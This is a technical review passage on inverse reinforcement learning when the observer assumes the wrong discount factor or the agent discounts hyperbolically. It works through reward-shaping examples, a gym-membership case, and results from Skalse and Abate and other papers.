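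Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any correct pair of planner and reward function can be used to compute the agent's policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the program for the pair. A program for the policy becomes a complete explanation once one adds a planner that ignores the rewards and runs it. The habit explanation is therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the true one. Reversing the signs of the rewards and making the planner minimise them also adds only a few lines.

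They argue less formally that the true explanation is probably much longer than the habit explanation, because it also has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes. This claim is harder to assess, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because simplicity would give no reason to prefer the true explanation even if the two were equally long.

A defender of simplicity could reply that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for maximising rewards, the first explanation might be the shortest. But choosing the language for this reason would mean assuming that people pursue their rewards.

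A more practical response is to make weaker assumptions about the planner rather than none. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019). They trained a neural network to reproduce how a simulated agent plans, which required either including some tasks with known rewards or assuming that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong planner, but the network planned only approximately, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

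Known rewards are a convincing answer. If a person can have $5 or $10 immediately and takes the $10, an observer who is sure that people prefer more money to less can rule out the second explanation. That is still an assumption about what people want, as Armstrong and Mindermann would point out, but few people would dispute it.

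## Inference when the assumed discounting is wrong

An observer who assumes a discount factor instead of estimating it will often choose a wrong value. The harm from this error depends on how the observer uses the inferred rewards.

### Reading patience as desire

Suppose an observer of the two-reward example knows that the early reward is 5, that the waiting steps earn nothing and that β is 1. The agent has γ = 0.9 and a late reward of 10, but its behaviour also fits γ = 0.5 and a late reward of 32.4. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 therefore infers a late reward of 32.4, mistaking the agent's patience for a stronger desire for the late reward.

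The inferred reward is the true one multiplied by (0.9/γ̂)², where γ̂ is the assumed discount factor. For a reward n steps away the exponent is n, so the error grows quickly with delay. The table shows what observers with different values of γ̂ infer, and what they then predict if the late reward moves two steps further away.

| Assumed γ | Inferred late reward | Predicted value of waiting four steps |
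|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 12.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

All these observers agree that waiting two steps is worth 8.1. In the original problem their two errors cancel, and they predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. With the longer delay, the observers who assumed 0.5 or 0.7 wrongly predict that the agent will usually take the 5.

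The opposite mistake is probably more common with people. An agent with γ = 0.5 and a late reward of 10 waits only 7.6% of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 infers a late reward of about 3.1 and concludes that the agent would prefer the early reward even without any delay, although the agent values the late one twice as much.

### Using the rewards with a different discount factor

Problems can also arise when the observer assumes the right γ but later plans with the inferred rewards using a different one. A designer might use a lower γ because their model of the environment is poor, or a higher one to serve an impatient person's long-term interests.

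Potential shaping can turn the waiting rewards 0, 0 and 10 into 9, −10 and 10 without changing behaviour at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, waiting is worth 2.5 under the original rewards, so an agent should take the 5. Under the shaped rewards, waiting is worth 9 − 5 + 2.5 = 6.5, so the agent should wait. This holds for the shaped rewards at every discount factor, because the value of waiting, 9 − 10γ + 10γ², never falls below 6.5.

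In general, if someone shapes the rewards with γ₁ and then evaluates them with γ₂, the terms no longer cancel. Apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, the agent effectively receives an extra reward of

(γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(s′)

each time it enters a state s′. In the example, this is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the first waiting state, which raises the value of waiting from 2.5 to 6.5. Since Φ can be as large as one likes, a tiny difference between the discount factors is enough to reverse a choice. With Φ = −300 in the first waiting state, the waiting rewards become −270, 300 and 10. At γ = 0.9, waiting is still worth 8.1. At γ = 0.89, it is worth 4.92, and the agent should take the 5.

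### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an observer can get away with a wrong behavioural model. The observer assumes a model f, while the agent really follows a model g. They call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour under f, they are equivalent, so that the observer would succeed if f were correct.
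- f and g differ for at least one reward function.
- f can explain every policy that g can produce.
- Whenever a reward function explains the agent's behaviour under f, it is equivalent to the agent's true reward function.

Two reward functions can be equivalent in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, they have the same optimal policies. In the stronger sense, they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a program may fail to find an optimal policy.

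By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any agent that takes every action at least some of the time, and the best ones most often. For example, an agent might wait exactly 60% of the time whenever waiting is better, no matter by how much. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will misjudge the size of the advantage but not which action is better. By the stronger standard, the model is robust only to a wrong β, which rescales the rewards. The assumption of perfect optimality isn't robust to anything by either standard.

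None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove this for any two different discount factors and any behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping. Such models include optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. The only condition on the environment is that in at least one state, the agent's action affects where it goes next.

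This proof requires the learned rewards to have exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct policies, and left the question open.

### Small errors in γ, large errors in the rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, returned to the question with a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the ranking of policies. They replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by changes across next states that leave expected rewards the same, and rescale it to length 1. Their measure is half the ordinary distance between the two results. It is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are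 close to 0.5, so learned rewards at that distance from the true ones provide almost no information about them.

Their new definition requires the learned rewards to be within a distance ε of the true ones. They prove that if the assumed γ is even slightly wrong, no model that ignores potential shaping meets this definition for any ε below 0.5. This holds whether one compares the policies using the true discount factor, the assumed one or some other.

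The rewards of −270, 300 and 10 show why. Suppose the agent's true γ is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. An agent with these rewards behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so the observer has to give the same answer for both. But at γ = 0.89, taking is better under one reward function and waiting is better under the other. The two functions rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, and no answer can be closer than 0.5 to both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this method of proof, which is to find two reward functions that lead the real agent to behave identically and show that they are far from each other.

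Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models with randomised choices can fail when γ is right but the observed policy is slightly inaccurate. In the example, an agent with rewards of 0.005 and 0.01 waits 50.08% of the time, while an agent with rewards of −0.005 and −0.01 waits 49.92% of the time. An observer would need hundreds of thousands of choices to tell these agents apart, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. Both agents are nearly indifferent between the options, which makes the failure less serious.

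### How much these results should worry an observer

All these results concern the worst case. One pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail, even if it works for nearly every other pair. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such counterexamples may be contrived, and the rewards of −270 and 300 that almost cancel are a fair example of this. By contrast, an observer who knows that the waiting steps earn nothing, and who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, infers a late reward of 10.23, an error of about 2%.

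An observer can therefore gain a lot by ruling out implausible reward functions. Suppose the true reward function has a 95% chance of belonging to some restricted set, the observer always picks its answer from that set, and the model is robust within it. Then the answer is acceptable at least 95% of the time. The difficulty is choosing a set that excludes the pairs of reward functions that undermine robustness but still contains the person's true reward function.

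In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate say that their negative result no longer holds for some sets of reward functions, such as those that reward only a single transition. They explain that γ then doesn't affect which policy is best. This is true when transitions are deterministic, but not in general. Suppose the only reward is for picking up some treasure, and an agent can either reach it at once with probability 0.5 or reach it for certain two steps later. The certain route is better only when γ² exceeds 0.5, the same threshold as in the two-reward example. The restriction does rule out large rewards that cancel each other, but it rarely fits people, because most care about more than one thing.

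In "On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan also found that small errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the rewards, but they gave conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions are hard to interpret and require a single best-fitting reward function, which behaviour rarely provides. They also object to measuring errors by the ordinary distance between reward functions, since two very close reward functions can rank policies in opposite orders, as the example with rewards of 0.005 and 0.01 shows.

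### Three models without exponential discounting

So far the agent has discounted exponentially, and only the value of γ has been in doubt. But many people's discounting seems closer to hyperbolic. In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can learn from such an agent if the observer knows exactly how it discounts.

They adapt the Boltzmann-rational model to the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents of the gym example. Each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), but they calculate Q differently. The resolute agent's Q-value is the value of the best plan, discounted from the starting date. The naive agent's is the value of the best plan, discounted from now. The sophisticated agent's is the value, discounted from now, of taking the action and then doing what it will actually want to do later. (The printed definition for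 the resolute agent doesn't discount the immediate reward. At the gym, this would make the agent go home after buying the membership, so it must be a slip.)

At the gym, the rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Going home is worth 0. With β = 1, the models give the following probabilities:

| Agent | Q-value of buying | Chance of buying | Q-value of exercising, after buying | Chance of exercising |
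|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| Naive | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Sophisticated | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% |

The sophisticated model needs a rule for ties. Suppose an agent with the same weights will later choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step after that. It will then be indifferent, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. But one step before the choice, the options are worth 1/2 and 2/3, so the value of reaching the choice depends on how the agent will break the tie. Skalse and Abate assume that it picks each tied action with equal probability.

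They also consider only episodic environments, which always end within a fixed number of steps, because the hyperbolic weights could otherwise add up to infinity.

### Two explanations for an unused membership

Skalse and Abate show that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions are indistinguishable to the observer if and only if, as with potential shaping, their Q-values in each state differ by the same number Φ(s) for every action. Given one reward function, every choice of Φ gives a reward function that the observer can't distinguish from it. This second reward function has no simple formula, but one can compute it by working backwards from the end of the process.

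Take the naive agent at the gym, and let Φ be 36 in the state where it enjoys the benefits and 0 elsewhere.

1. The reward for the benefits falls from 30 to −6.
2. The Q-value of exercising has to stay at −1. The benefits now contribute −6/2 = −3, so the reward for exercising must be 2.
3. The Q-value of buying has to stay at 1. Seen from the start, exercising after buying would add 2/2 − 6/3 = −1, so the best plan is now to buy the membership and go home. The reward for buying must therefore be 1.

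An agent with rewards of 1, 2 and −6 buys and exercises exactly as often as the original agent. But the original agent wants to get fit and gives in to temptation, while the new one enjoys having a membership and would be worse off if it exercised. At γ = 0.9, exercising is worth 8.9 from the start with the original rewards and −2.1 with the new ones. A friend who wanted to help would therefore encourage only the original agent to exercise.

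A sophisticated agent presents a similar problem. Rewards of −1, 2 and −6 reproduce its behaviour, so the observer can't tell whether the agent stays away because it knows it would not exercise or because it doesn't want the results.

### What the general theorems establish

Suppose an agent weights rewards by one discount function, d₁, and an observer wants to compute a policy for another, d₂. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two functions differ at any delay that can occur, there is an environment in which the agent's behaviour can't determine that policy. In that environment, whatever the true rewards are, some other reward function fits the behaviour equally well and gives a different policy under d₂.

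The environment in the proof is much like the two-reward example. With k = 0.25, a hyperbolic agent gives a reward two steps away a weight of 2/3. Lowering the early reward from 5 to −15 and the late reward from 10 to −20 doesn't change its behaviour, because both options lose 20 in discounted value. At γ = 0.9, waiting is better under the original rewards, but taking the early reward is better under the new ones, since −15 is greater than the late reward's discounted value of −16.2.

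One specially built environment might not matter in practice, so their other theorem covers nearly all episodic environments. The environment only has to let the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching some nonterminal state. To cover this many environments, the theorem also requires the two discount functions to differ at a delay of one step. It therefore doesn't apply to a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25 and an exponential discounter with γ = 0.8, who both give the next step a weight of 0.8.

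Skalse and Abate state this theorem for all three models, but it can't be right for resolute agents. Suppose a resolute agent with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 sometimes starts at a choice between 5 now and 12 one step later, and sometimes starts one step before that choice. When it starts at the choice, waiting is better by 12/2 − 5 = 1. When it starts one step earlier, waiting is better by 12/3 − 5/2 = 1.5. If the observer knows that waiting itself earns nothing, only rewards of 5 and 12 fit both numbers. If the observer doesn't know this, the behaviour still determines the late reward and the difference between the two immediate rewards, which is enough to predict the choice under any other discounting. With exponential discounting, the second number would be γ times the first and would add no information. The argument for naive and sophisticated agents doesn't have this problem.

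Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL can't identify the "correct optimal policy" for an agent that discounts non-exponentially. But their theorems apply equally to an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 whose rewards someone wants to use at γ = 0.5, so the difficulty comes from changing the discounting rather than from hyperbolic discounting itself. The observer can still predict what the agent will do in the same environment, since every reward function that fits its behavior gives the same predictions. The theorems also show only that a misleading reward function exists, not that an observer with sensible prior beliefs would choose it.

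The conclusion is stronger for preference elicitation. Someone who wants to help the gym-goer has to decide which of its conflicting preferences to serve, and may well choose a more patient standard than the one it acts on. In that case, the observed behaviour doesn't determine what would be best for the gym-goer.

### Modelling the inconsistency

The theorems assume that the observer knows how the agent discounts. In the gym example, an observer who wrongly assumes exponential discounting does worse. Suppose this observer sees the naive agent buy a membership 73% of the time and exercise 27% of the time, and knows that going home is worth 0. Under exponential discounting, an agent that would rather go home than exercise gains nothing from having the membership later, so the purchase must be worth 1 in itself, whatever γ is. The observer must therefore wrongly conclude that the agent likes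 having a membership.

Now suppose the observer knows that the membership costs 1. Exponential discounting can't explain the behaviour at all. But an observer who assumes naive hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 can set up two equations, where e is the reward for exercising and b is the reward for the benefits:

e + b/2 = −1 and −1 + e/2 + b/3 = 1

The only solution is e = −16 and b = 30, the true rewards. An exponential discounter's choices would have revealed only e + γb, so here the agent's inconsistency gives the observer extra information.

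Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built this kind of inconsistency into Bayesian inference in "Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" (2016). Their agents walk through a neighbourhood to choose a place to eat. They can be naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, or have false beliefs about what is open. One agent heads for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, and another takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program infers preferences, beliefs and biases together, so it can attribute the stop to temptation instead of a settled preference for doughnuts. People asked to interpret the same behaviour also explained it by systematic departures from optimal choice. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret each other's behaviour, but not necessarily of what causes that behaviour.

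Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan studied a wider range of biases in "Human irrationality" (2021). They represented each bias as a change to the Bellman equation and simulated how well an observer could infer the rewards. They found that treating a systematically biased agent as noisy could be worse than making no inference. The two-reward example shows how. Suppose the late reward is 10, but observers initially think it is equally likely to be 10 or 4. An agent with γ = 0.6 takes the 5. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 then lowers the probability of 10 from 50% to about 5%, while one who knows the true γ lowers it only to 45%.

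They also found that a biased agent can reveal more about its rewards than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. For instance, suppose the late reward is either 10 or 20 and the agent makes no mistakes. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from its choice. An agent with γ = 0.6 waits only for the 20, so the observer can tell from a single choice which reward it is.

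One can also hold the rewards fixed and infer the discount function. Matthias Schultheis, Constantin Rothkopf and Heinz Koeppl's *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derived a Bellman equation for continuous time and arbitrary discount functions, and used it to recover properties of the discount function from decisions in two simulated problems. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), they also noticed that earlier work on hyperbolic discounting had overlooked the need for policies that change with time. The method in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, which lets the policy change, reached high returns faster than the earlier approach. That method is for planning, but an observer must also account for changes over time, because averaging a resolute agent's choices over different dates discards the information that identified the rewards of 5 and 12.

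### A small simulation

Direct tests of ordinary IRL on hyperbolic agents are scarce. One, Zatezalo's bachelor's thesis *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (2023), applied maximum-entropy IRL to simulated agents in a 6 × 6 grid with a small, a medium and a big reward. An almost undiscounted agent (γ = 0.995) reached the big reward in 46% of its trajectories, while an agent with γ = 0.9 reached it in only 9% and went to the medium reward in 73%. IRL recovered the agents' preference for the big reward only when γ was above 0.95. The failure at lower values is the error described at the start of this section, in which impatience is mistaken for a lack of interest.

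Zatezalo then compared the behaviour produced by the learned rewards with the behaviour learned from the almost undiscounted agent. For sophisticated hyperbolic agents, the similarity fell from 42.6% at k = 0.02 to 30.6% at k = 0.2. For naive agents, it fell from 39% at k = 0.02 to 24.7% at k = 0.1. But it was also only 44.7% for the exponential agent with γ = 0.9, and it dropped unexpectedly to 20.7% at γ = 0.7 and 0.8. Zatezalo doubts that the simulated agents fully captured naive and sophisticated behaviour, and the percentages reflect both discounting and random variation between trajectories. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that hyperbolic discounting does more harm than steep exponential discounting.

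### When a shorter horizon helps

An observer may sometimes do better by deliberately using a discount factor that is too low. Yiqing Xu, Finale Doshi-Velez and David Hsu found in "On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2023) that when demonstrations were few, programs that used a shorter horizon than the expert's often learned faster and reproduced the expert's behaviour better. They attribute this to overfitting, as in Jiang and colleagues' work on planning with an estimated model. With a long horizon, many different policies can fit the demonstrations, including some that fit only by accident. They suggest estimating the horizon together with the rewards and choosing it by cross-validation.

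This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who assume unlimited data and ask whether the inferred rewards are right, whereas Xu and colleagues have limited data and ask whether the resulting policy matches the expert's. In the two-reward example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.5 misestimates the late reward by a factor of more than three but still predicts the agent's choices perfectly. That error is acceptable in a program that only has to imitate an expert in a familiar environment. But a horizon picked for its predictive accuracy can give the wrong answer if the aim is to find out how much the agent wants the late reward, or to choose on the agent's behalf when the delay changes.
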